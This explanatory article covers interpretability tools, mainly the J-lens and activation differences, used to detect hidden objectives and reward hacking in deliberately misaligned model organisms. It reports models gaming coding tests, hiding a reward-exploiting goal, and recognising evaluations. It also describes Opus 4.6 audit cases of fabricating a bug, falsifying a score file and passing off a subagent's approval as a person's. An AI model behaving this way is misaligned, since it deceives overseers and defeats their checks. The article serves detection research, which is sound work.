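# Reading a language model's hidden states to find behaviour its outputs do not show

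## Why a model's outputs can leave a tendency unseen

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called hidden states, which users never see. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make sense of these numbers. Some researchers use them to look for behaviour that a model's text does not reveal, such as a goal that someone deliberately trained into the model or an unstated recognition that the conversation is a test. The search is hardest on neutral prompts, such as a sum or an ordinary coding task, which give the behaviour no occasion to appear. If the answer also looks ordinary, any evidence of the behaviour has to come from the hidden states.

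### From text to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then uses a lookup table to turn each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each list has 12,288 entries, according to Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. A layer is one round of computation and has two parts. The attention part works out, for each position in the text, which earlier positions matter to it, and copies information across from them. Nothing else in the network moves information between words. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, transforming whatever has gathered there. Neither part overwrites the list it started from. Each adds its result to it:

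state after attention = old state + attention update

state after the layer = state after attention + feed-forward update

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running list its usual name, the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, but that does no computing itself. A layer's addition stays in place unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

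An activation, or hidden state, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representation" for the same thing, as many researchers do. Given a prompt of a hundred tokens, a model of GPT-3's size computes 9,600 activations, or about 118 million numbers, before it produces the first word of its answer.

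At the first layer, an activation holds little more than the identity of its own token. By the last layer, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the prediction can be computed from the activation in one step. This step, the unembedding, uses a fixed table with a row of weights for every word in the vocabulary. The program multiplies the final activation by each word's weights and adds up the products to get that word's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The program draws one word from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. So at each step the reader sees only one word from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and nothing else that the layers computed.

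Training sets a model's weights. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model, typically on a narrower set of examples and to change how it behaves. It changes the weights but normally not the layout, so the original and fine-tuned models have matching layers. A researcher can therefore give both models the same text and compare their activations number by number.

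### What a direction is

A single entry in an activation rarely means anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, would change the individual entries but not the model's behaviour.

Researchers look for directions in activation space, which are vectors with as many entries as the activation itself, and take each one to stand for a concept. To read an activation along a direction, they multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products. A large result means that the activation points far along the direction, which they take as a sign that the concept is strongly present. One activation typically has a noticeable reading along many directions at once, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the number in the thousands. There may well be more directions in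 use than there are entries in the activation, since a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that networks represent all their features as directions from the claim that they represent some of them this way. The stronger claim is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weaker claim has not been refuted, partly because it is so hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement of this kind has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition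 of the concept and the set of test texts. A direction that tracks "deception" at one layer of one model may not track it in another model, or even at another layer of the same model. Researchers also choose the label themselves, and it can be wrong.

### Two states, one word

In a simplified model, the activation is two numbers and the vocabulary is two words, "yes" and "no". The score for "yes" is the first number, and the score for "no" is always zero. An activation of (3, 0) then gives "yes" a probability of e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 95%. An activation of (3, 2) gives the same probability, because the second number doesn't affect the scores. Someone who sees only the output therefore can't tell the two states apart, however many words they sample. A tool that reads the activation along the direction (0, 1) can distinguish them, because it gets 0 for the first state and 2 for the second.

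This difference matters only if a later part of the network uses the second number. Suppose the two states occur halfway through the network, and a later layer subtracts twice the second number from the first whenever a certain phrase occurs in the prompt. Both states still lead to "yes" if the phrase is absent. When it is present, (3, 0) stays the same but (3, 2) becomes (−1, 2), and the probability of "yes" falls to 27%. The second number can also have an effect at a later word if attention copies it there. Both effects require the number to be present before the last layer, because the state that leaves the last layer goes only to the output step. This is one reason researchers mostly read the intermediate layers.

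Real models nearly ignore some parts of an activation when computing word scores. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, ranked directions by how strongly the unembedding responds to them and called the bottom 5% "dark" because they barely affect the word scores. Attention always has a fixed total to distribute, and Cancedda found that in Meta's Llama 2 models the dark directions mainly help it put the surplus on the first token, where it does no harm. More recently, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, conclude that models also rely on the dark directions to use information from the prompt, heavily in Qwen3-8B and only mildly in Llama-3.1-8B.

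Training for next-word prediction can produce information that has no bearing on the next word. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, training rewards a computation at one position because attention at a later position will use the result. In circuit sharing, a computation that is useful at some positions also runs at positions where it isn't needed, because a transformer applies the same weights everywhere. How much pre-caching occurs in ordinary language is uncertain. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that models mostly compute what helps with the next word, and that the same information then happens to serve later words too. Circuit sharing is the bigger problem for anyone reading hidden states, because a concept can show up in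 an activation where the model makes no use of it.

### How outputs mislead

There are three quite different reasons why a model's text might fail to show what the model is disposed to do.

The simplest reason is that nobody tested the situation that triggers the behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to black-box software testing, where a tester sees only inputs and outputs, so passing the tests establishes something only about the paths they exercised. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, quantifies the problem for triggers that are rare in testing but common in use. If an evaluator runs *m* tests and each has a chance ε of containing the trigger, the expected number of hits is *m*ε. As long as that number stays small and bounded, no evaluator who sees only outputs can reliably estimate the risk in deployment.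 If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a thousand random tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and ten thousand will miss it about 37% of the time. Srivastava also gives a cryptographic version of the result, under the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key. No feasible amount of testing by someone without the key would reveal a trigger built on such a function.

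These are worst-case results, and a real trigger may be far easier to find by chance. They also don't establish whether reading hidden states works better than testing outputs. Hidden states can reveal a tendency whose trigger hasn't been tested only if the tendency leaves some trace in them when the trigger is absent. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee such a trace, so experiments have to determine whether there is one.

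A model can also reason without writing the reasoning down. Many models now produce a chain of thought, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes as text that models write to themselves while reasoning. This text is useful evidence, but it is still output, produced word by word through the same unembedding as everything else, and it can leave out intermediate steps that the layers compute. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers "8", and the intermediate step, "spider", appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. A harmful goal can go unstated in the same way. If a coding assistant picks a weak encryption method without comment, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it made a mistake or was carrying out a trained-in goal of sabotage. These two explanations lead to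 different predictions about the next code it writes.

A model's outputs can also leave a tendency unseen if the model recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an international assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit. An evaluator who worries about an untried trigger can run more tests, but a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* also allows for this, noting that even exhaustive testing within one regime may fail to separate two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour there but different behaviour elsewhere. This could happen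 without any plotting by the model, if training had taught it to give its most careful answers to prompts that resemble tests.

### Tendencies and concepts

A model has a latent tendency when it is disposed to behave in some way under some conditions, but the output being examined does not show it. A claim that a model has such a tendency is a claim about what the model would do, so it is incomplete unless it states the conditions. "This model is deceptive," for example, states none. A more useful claim is "When a coding request mentions a certain company, this model inserts a security flaw more often than the model it was fine-tuned from." Anyone with access to both models can test this by writing such requests and counting how often each model inserts a flaw.

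Tools that look inside a model mostly provide evidence that a concept is present, at least at first, which is weaker than evidence of a tendency. The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Either can indicate that a concept such as fraud is present, but a model summarising a newspaper report on fraud will presumably represent it, and a model about to refuse to help with fraud should too. The concept may also be present because of shared circuits, without affecting anything the model writes, or the direction being read may track a related concept instead. Nor does a concept's absence rule out a tendency, because the concept may not appear in the activations until the trigger does.

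In the two-number example, a 2 in the second place shows that something is present. A researcher can test whether the model uses the 2 by removing it while the model runs. In a full-size model, the equivalent is directional ablation, which deletes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. The tendency in the example is to switch from "yes" to "no" when the phrase appears. If the prompt contains the phrase, removing the 2 brings the likely answer back to "yes", which shows that the model uses it. On any other prompt the answer stays the same, so a researcher who has never seen the phrase could wrongly conclude that the 2 does not matter.

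To test how well hidden-state methods find tendencies that outputs don't show, researchers deliberately train models to have a known fault, often by fine-tuning. Such a model is called a model organism. Because the researchers chose the fault, they can first supply the conditions that trigger it and confirm that the behaviour occurs, then remove those conditions and check whether a given method still finds a sign of it. Nobody knows in advance which faults an ordinary commercial model has, so a suspicious reading from one remains a hypothesis until someone finds the conditions that bring out the behaviour.

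## Reading a model's internal words on neutral prompts

Researchers can remove the trigger from a prompt and check whether the hidden states still carry a sign of the fault. This is a kind of ablation, an experiment that removes something to see what changes. It could be called "neutral-prompt ablation", though no published study seems to use that name. Researchers at Anthropic ran tests of this design on two model organisms in 2026.

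The design has four steps:

1. The researchers write prompts that give the behaviour no occasion to appear. For a model trained to slip product recommendations into its advice, "What is 17 times 23?" would do.
2. They run the model and confirm that its answers look ordinary.
3. They read the activations at positions and layers chosen in advance.
4. They give the same prompts to a clean control model, ideally one with the same training apart from the part that introduced the fault, and take the same readings.

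Both models process the same text, so a reading that appears only in the suspect model must come from a difference in training. A reading that appears in both comes from the prompt or from training they share. If neither model shows anything, the tendency may leave no trace without its trigger, or the readout may be unable to detect the trace. The choice of control matters a lot, because if the suspect model was trained on thousands of documents about cheating and the control on none, a difference between them could reflect exposure to the topic and have little to do with any inclination to cheat.

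In interpretability, "ablation" usually means changing the model and leaving the prompt alone. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region gives a clue to what it does. Researchers set some activations to zero, replace them with an average, add noise to them or copy in values from another input. Directional ablation is a narrower version of these methods. All of them test whether the model uses a representation, whereas neutral-prompt ablation leaves the model intact and tests whether the representation persists when the text gives no reason for it.

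Reading internal words on neutral prompts resembles an older method, input ablation, which *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) illustrates with image classifiers. Researchers mask the object in the foreground and check whether the classifier can still name it. If it can, the classifier must be relying on the background. A neutral prompt similarly leaves out the content that would call for the behaviour, so any sign of the behaviour that remains comes from the model itself.

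### How the Jacobian lens works

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took the readings with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool they introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It outputs a ranked list of words the model may say, either next or later in the text.

The derivation starts with a small nudge. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, then lets the model carry on. The final-layer state at that position changes, and attention can carry the change to later positions as well. If the nudge is small enough, the change in the final state at position *t′* is close to proportional to it, so a table of numbers can describe the relationship:

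J(*t*, *t′*) = ∂h(final, *t′*) / ∂h(ℓ, *t*)

This table is called a Jacobian matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much the *i*-th number of the final state changes per unit change in the *j*-th number of the earlier activation. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions, the table would have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries.

Gurnee and colleagues compute these tables for a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from something close to ordinary pretraining data. They then average over the texts, over all starting positions, and over the starting position and every position after it:

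J_ℓ = average of J(*t*, *t′*) over texts, *t*, and *t′* ≥ *t*

They need to do this only once per layer. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by the averaged table, which estimates what *h* would typically contribute to the final state. They then treat the result as if it were a real final state. They rescale it, as the model does before its output step, and apply the unembedding:

word scores = unembedding × rescale(J_ℓ × *h*)

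Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and its score depends on how far the activation points along that direction. Sorting the tokens by score gives the list. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, the team computed the Jacobians only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

Averaging the Jacobian over many unrelated texts separates what an activation means in general from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, strengthening the "spider" representation makes the model more likely to say "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would mix up "spider" with "8". In most other text, strengthening "spider" doesn't particularly favour "8", but it does make the model more likely to say "spider" later, so the effect on "spider" remains in the average while the effect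 on "8" becomes negligible.

For example, in the two-number model from the previous section, the score for "yes" is the first number, and a later layer subtracts twice the second number from it if the prompt contains a certain phrase. On a prompt without the phrase, changing the second number slightly doesn't affect the score, so the Jacobian for "yes" is (1, 0). With the phrase, it is (1, −2). If a quarter of the texts contain the phrase, the average Jacobian is (1, −0.5). If we ignore the rescaling, the lens then gives the state (3, 0) a score of 3 and the state (3, 2) a score of 3 − 1 = 2, so it can distinguish them even on a prompt without the phrase. If none of the texts contain the phrase, the average is (1, 0) and both states score 3.

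By the same reasoning, the lens could miss a hidden goal that affects the output only under a very rare trigger. It is more likely to detect such a goal if the goal uses the same directions as words the model outputs in ordinary text. "Reward" is common enough to have such a direction, and a model with a goal about rewards may well use it.

### The logit lens and other checks

The J-lens improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation. The logit lens assumes that the remaining layers leave the activation unchanged, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ in the formula above with the identity matrix. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network but less so in earlier layers, because the layers that follow change how the model encodes things.

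*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens with the J-lens on Google's small open model Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" rank highest.

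The J-lens also counts effects on later words, which the logit lens ignores. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses this difference in an invited response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at once, although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A tool that measures only effects on the next word is therefore unlikely to list it. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position do only mildly better than the logit lens in the original paper's tests.

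Those tests used six sets of prompts for which Gurnee and colleagues already knew the unspoken intermediate step. The J-lens recovered the step more reliably than the logit lens on all six, by a small margin on two and a large one on four. The team also tested whether the model uses what the lens lists. When they swapped the "spider" component of the activations for "ant", the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Such swaps produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5. So the listed words often correspond to something the model uses, at least in short factual puzzles where the intermediate step is known.

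The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network and only predictions of the next word in the last few layers. So the team reads the layers between, which it calls the workspace layers.

### A hidden objective on an arithmetic question

The clearest neutral-prompt result comes from a model organism that Marks and colleagues built for a contest between auditing teams. Developers often train an assistant to produce responses that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Marks and colleagues trained their model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring answers that recommend bottled water or recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it to cater to those biases and to hide this from users.

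Gurnee and colleagues gave three kinds of prompt to this model and to a baseline without the implanted objective. Neutral prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?", were unrelated to the biases. Quirk-eliciting prompts, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, touched on one of the biases, in this case the model's inclination to add chocolate. Goal-probing prompts asked the model about itself. The team applied the J-lens at the start of each response, counted how often "reward" or "bias" appeared in each workspace layer's top 25 words, and summed the counts.

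In the misaligned model, the two words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt. The counts were highest on the quirk-eliciting prompts and slightly lower, but still substantial, on the neutral and goal-probing ones. Neither word appeared on any prompt in the baseline, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the misaligned model at the same positions.

This is good evidence that the training had a lasting effect that appears without a trigger, because an arithmetic question has nothing to do with rewards or bias and the baseline's count was zero. The logit lens result also matters when testing an unknown model. Two tools read the same activations and only one found the words, so finding nothing with a single tool is weak evidence that a model has no such effect.

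Most of the top words at this position describe the model itself, such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", but "reward" and "bias" also appear. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model has a standing representation of its hidden objective alongside its representation of itself. But Marks and colleagues trained the model both to believe something about reward models and to act on that belief, and "reward" and "bias" are the natural words for the belief. A model that held the belief but had no inclination to exploit it might produce the same list. Training such a model as a second control would help show whether the words reflect the objective or only the belief.

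The words also give only a vague idea of the model's behaviour. An auditor who saw "reward" and "bias" on an arithmetic question would have reason to look further, but could not infer from those words that the model would put chocolate in a banana bread recipe.

### Deception words on ordinary coding requests

The other model organism, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task asks, for instance by making the tests pass with code that doesn't work. They first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it on real coding environments with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The model learned to cheat on a large fraction of the tasks, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. A final round of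 safety training made it behave well in chat-like evaluations, but it still misbehaved when working on coding tasks as an agent.

Gurnee and colleagues used 40 coding prompts to test a clean baseline and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each of the three stages. Twenty prompts were requests for a function for the user's own system, with no mention of tests. The other 20 were requests for code that would pass a test function shown in the prompt. Only the prompts without tests are strictly neutral, because a reward hacker would exploit a visible test.

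For each prompt, the team counted how often words from a fixed list appeared in the top 10 across the workspace layers. The list included "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and variants of these. They took the count at three places:

- at the colon after the label "Assistant", before the model had written anything
- at the word "I", after forcing the response to begin with it
- over the first 20 tokens of the model's own response, as an average

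The signal was strongest at the forced "I", where the four checkpoints compared as follows.

| Checkpoint | Training it has had | Deception words on coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Supervised training, no documents about cheating, no reinforcement learning | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Fine-tuning on documents that describe coding hacks | Already substantial |
| After coding practice | The same, plus reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Strongest |
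| After safety training | The same, plus safety training | Weaker, but still present |

One of the requests was for a function that checks credit card numbers with the Luhn algorithm, a standard checksum. At the forced "I", the baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The other three checkpoints had "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately" near the top of their lists. The request did not call for deception, and there was no test to cheat on. Across the full set, the signal appeared on both kinds of coding prompt.

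On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no signal in any of the four checkpoints. The reward hacker differs in this from the model with the hidden objective, for which the lens showed a signal on plain arithmetic. An auditor who tried only arithmetic and general conversation would have passed all three faulty checkpoints. It is therefore hard to decide how neutral a prompt should be, since a prompt too close to the trigger may itself account for the signal, while the signal may vanish on one too far from it.

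The lens showed no signs of misalignment on the other prompts, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as consistent with misalignment specific to coding. That explanation fits the checkpoint after safety training, which behaves well in chat. It fits the checkpoint before safety training less well, because the paper describes that one as broadly misaligned. Either the earlier checkpoint's wider misbehaviour also depends on something in coding or agent tasks, or the lens missed it.

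The researchers forced the model's first word to be "I", and the signal was weaker when they averaged over text that the model chose. They tentatively suggest that the disposition is tied to the model's identity, which the word "I" would bring up. An auditor can easily force the first word on a private copy of the model, but someone monitoring ordinary conversations would have to rely on the weaker signal.

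### What the words might mean

The second row of the table fits least well with the idea that the lens detects an intention to deceive. At that stage, the model had been trained on documents about cheating, but reinforcement learning had not yet rewarded it for cheating. The deception words already appeared, so they may only reflect the content of those documents.

Alternatively, the checkpoint may already have had some tendency to cheat, since documents that describe a behaviour can make a model more inclined towards it. Comparing how often each checkpoint cheats with the strength of its signal would begin to test this. The later checkpoints modestly support this reading, since the signal grew once the model had learned to cheat in practice. It then shrank with safety training, as expected if it tracked misbehaviour overall. But the model still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks at that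 point, so a weaker signal doesn't show that coding tasks had become safe.

The words are also ambiguous. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues report "fake", "fraud" and "injection" in Claude Opus 4.5 as it read fabricated search results. The model had apparently recognised that someone was trying to deceive it, and was not deceiving anyone itself. "Fake" and "fictional" also appear in Sonnet 4.5 during a staged blackmail scenario, which the team interprets as a sign that the model recognises a test. A count of "fake" can rise because a model plans to fake something, because it suspects that the request is fake, or because fakery is the topic. "Secretly" and "deliberately" suggest intent more clearly, but the count combines all these words.

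Gurnee and colleagues say which words they counted for each organism but not how they chose them. In both cases the words match a fault that the researchers already knew about. If they settled on the list after looking at some of the readouts, the counts will overstate how well the lens would do on an unfamiliar model. An auditor could instead work without a list, by collecting every word that is frequent in the suspect model's readouts and absent from the control's, then asking someone who doesn't know the fault to guess it. That would be a harder test and closer to a real audit.

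Each organism also had only one clean baseline. Forty prompts give a fair idea of how much the signal varies between prompts, but all 40 went to the same four checkpoints from the same line of training. The results don't show how often a harmless model would produce deception words after, say, fine-tuning on crime novels or cybersecurity manuals. Gurnee and colleagues propose the J-lens as a screening tool for trained-in misalignment. Using it that way requires knowing this false alarm rate, and two baselines are far too few to estimate it.

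The experiments indicate that fine-tuning can leave traces related to its content, and that the J-lens can detect them on neutral prompts, sometimes when the logit lens can't. There is much weaker evidence that the traces represent an intention rather than a topic.

### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it cannot directly name a concept that takes several tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and in the blackmail scenario the lens produces only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tested this limitation on 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The lens did well when the step was a single token, but its success fell sharply as the number of tokens grew. The hidden-objective organism was an easy case in this respect, because "reward" and "bias" are both single tokens. A goal such as "recommend products from a particular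 supplier" has no obvious one-word name.

The list also doesn't show how its words relate to one another. "User", "trick" and "assistant" could appear together without showing who is tricking whom. At some positions the top words make no sense to the researchers, and they don't know whether this is noise or content they fail to recognise.

Practised behaviour may be a bigger problem for safety. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Across 11 passages, Gurnee and colleagues found that number words were essentially absent from the lens while the model did this, though it broke its lines at about the right place. When they asked for the character count, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly. So a model can use information competently without the lens showing it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that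 a harmful behaviour might become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough, and they don't claim that monitoring with the J-lens is sufficient. A clean reading may therefore not rule out a thoroughly practised habit, which would be among the more worrying faults to overlook.

The invited commentators differ on how much the readings show. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses during an audit. He also expects many false positives, from errors in the method or from people misreading the lists, and doesn't think the lens will reliably flag everything important.

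In their contribution to Dehaene and colleagues, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache count the signs of deception in the misaligned models among the clear indicators of covert deliberation. That seems too strong, at least for the reward hacker. Deliberation could explain the internal words "secretly" and "trick" at the start of a response, but a checkpoint that had only been fine-tuned on documents also produced such words. Nanda's more cautious use of the lens is easier to defend, because a false alarm does little harm if the next step is to test the behaviour directly.

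### Readings from the Opus 4.6 audit

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to Claude Opus 4.6, a model in which nobody had implanted a fault. They used transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit. These prompts weren't neutral, because each transcript already contained behaviour that the auditors wanted to understand.

In one transcript, the model looked for a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and found none. It then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception. In another transcript, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared while it was typing the false values. "Realistic" appeared in the sentence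 where it decided to make the edit, which the researchers take as a likely sign that it was trying to make the numbers look plausible.

In a third case, the model had a subordinate agent approve one of its actions, then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens listed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.

These readings are evidence on whether a model's wrong output was deliberate or a mistake. There is no obvious reason for a model to represent "manipulation" while entering wrong numbers by accident. But the examples were selected, there was no clean model for comparison, and the researchers didn't remove the representations to see whether the behaviour would change. The representations may have helped produce the deception or only accompanied it.

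The prompt can also supply the words, as the remaining case shows. A tool returned an incorrect value, and the model substituted the correct one without telling the user. "Secret" appeared in the lens just after the wrong value arrived, which looks like a reaction to it. But "hiding" had appeared before the tool returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues trace that word to the model's instructions, which described its tool calls as private.

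## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original on unrelated text

The Opus 4.6 readings had no clean model for comparison, but a fine-tuned model can be compared with its original. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They used ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, so this is another neutral-prompt test, with the original model as the control.

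### How the subtraction works

The researchers take 10,000 samples of pretraining text and run the first five tokens of each through both models. At the middle layer, they record the two activations at each position *j* and subtract:

δ(*j*) = h_fine-tuned(*j*) − h_original(*j*)

They then average δ(*j*) over all the texts, separately for each position, which leaves five vectors.

Averaging the differences across texts removes whatever depends on the particular text. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the differences on three texts are (1, 2), (−2, 2) and (1, 2). Their average is (0, 2). The changes in the first number cancel out, and the change that fine-tuning makes on every text remains. For the same reason, the method is badly suited to finding a change that appears only under a rare trigger. If one text in 10,000 contains the trigger, averaging divides the resulting change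 by 10,000.

Using only the opening tokens also means the method takes little compute. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the models don't need to process the rest of each text, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. Minder and colleagues also tried positions up to 128 and found that later ones generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, though still some.

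A reader can't interpret a vector with thousands of entries directly, so the team turns it into words in several ways. One is the logit lens, applied to the difference as if it were an activation. Another is Patchscope, which uses the model's own predictions to put the vector into words. The researchers write a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is represented at the last position. They overwrite the activation there with a scaled copy of the difference and record which words the model predicts. Words from the prompt tend to appear among the predictions too, so they use three prompts and keep only the tokens that rank high in all of them. Patchscope gave clearer results than the logit lens.

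The team also steers the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference at every position while it answers unrelated questions. They increase the multiple as long as a grading model rates at least eight answers in ten as coherent. Such strong steering exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, so the steered text is not a sample of what the model would write by itself.

Other researchers have since kept the subtraction but changed the reading step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* passes the averaged difference through the original model's J-lens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in sentences.

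### A preference for cats, learned from numbers

With most model organisms, it is hard to tell whether the difference between the fine-tuned model and its original reflects a tendency or just the subject of the training text. Cloud and colleagues made one that comes closer to separating the two. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, only on sequences of numbers, and it came to prefer cats. They call this subliminal learning because a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

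When Minder and colleagues subtracted the original Qwen model's hidden states from this model's on random web text, Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top ten tokens. The reading was faint, because an arrow symbol, probably left over from the prompt format, took about 95% of the probability. Steering had a much more obvious effect. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". A language model given only these readings, and unable to question the organism, correctly inferred that the organism had learned to love cats.

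The training data consisted of numbers, so the word "cat" cannot have come from its topic. The difference in this case reflects something the model acquired that matches its later behaviour. This is better evidence of a link to a tendency than any list of cake words from a model trained on documents about cake. But it comes from a single model organism, which Minder and colleagues used because it was the only openly available one that reliably showed the preference.

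### How much an automated investigator could recover

The cat model was one of 33 organisms, built on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as that professional bakers set the oven to 450°F or that Roman concrete absorbs methane. Six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. This training can produce emergent misalignment, in which a model taught to misbehave in one narrow area also misbehaves in others. The remaining six played a guessing game in which the model keeps a word secret and gives hints.

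A grading model judged 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and model. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the grader knew what the fine-tuning was about and only the best of five positions was reported. A fairer test is whether someone who doesn't know what the fine-tuning was about can find out.

Minder and colleagues asked GPT-5 to act as an investigator and describe what the model had been fine-tuned for. It received the word lists, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 ordinary prompts. Some versions could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The rival investigator had the same access to both models and their normal answers to the same 20 prompts, but not the word lists or steered answers. Another model graded each description from 1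 to 5, and the team averaged the grades over five runs.

| Investigator | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% of organisms | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings alone were more useful than 50 well-chosen questions. The result also held with a weaker investigator, a version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering. It reached a grade of 2 on 97% of organisms with the readings, against 12% when it could only prompt, although this comparison was run only once. Prompting did well on the guessing-game models, which described the game when asked.

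However, a grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a false-fact organism, it requires only the rough topic. For a model trained on bad medical advice, "medicine" is enough, even if the investigator shows no sign of noticing anything wrong with the advice. From the readings alone, the investigator reliably detected misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six harmful-advice organisms. For an auditor looking for danger, this result matters more than the 91%.

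The investigator's instructions were to identify a fine-tuning objective, so it also knew there was something to find. The scores therefore don't show how often it would flag a harmless model.

### Why the traces are there

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. A normal training set covers many topics, so a model has to infer the topic of each text from the words it has already processed. If all 40,000 training documents are about baking cakes, the model can skip this inference and improve its predictions by always favouring words related to cake. The training data contains no texts on other topics, such as tax law, where this bias would make its predictions worse. The bias then appears on the first tokens of any text.

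To test this, they ran both models side by side and undid the lean. At every position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original's:

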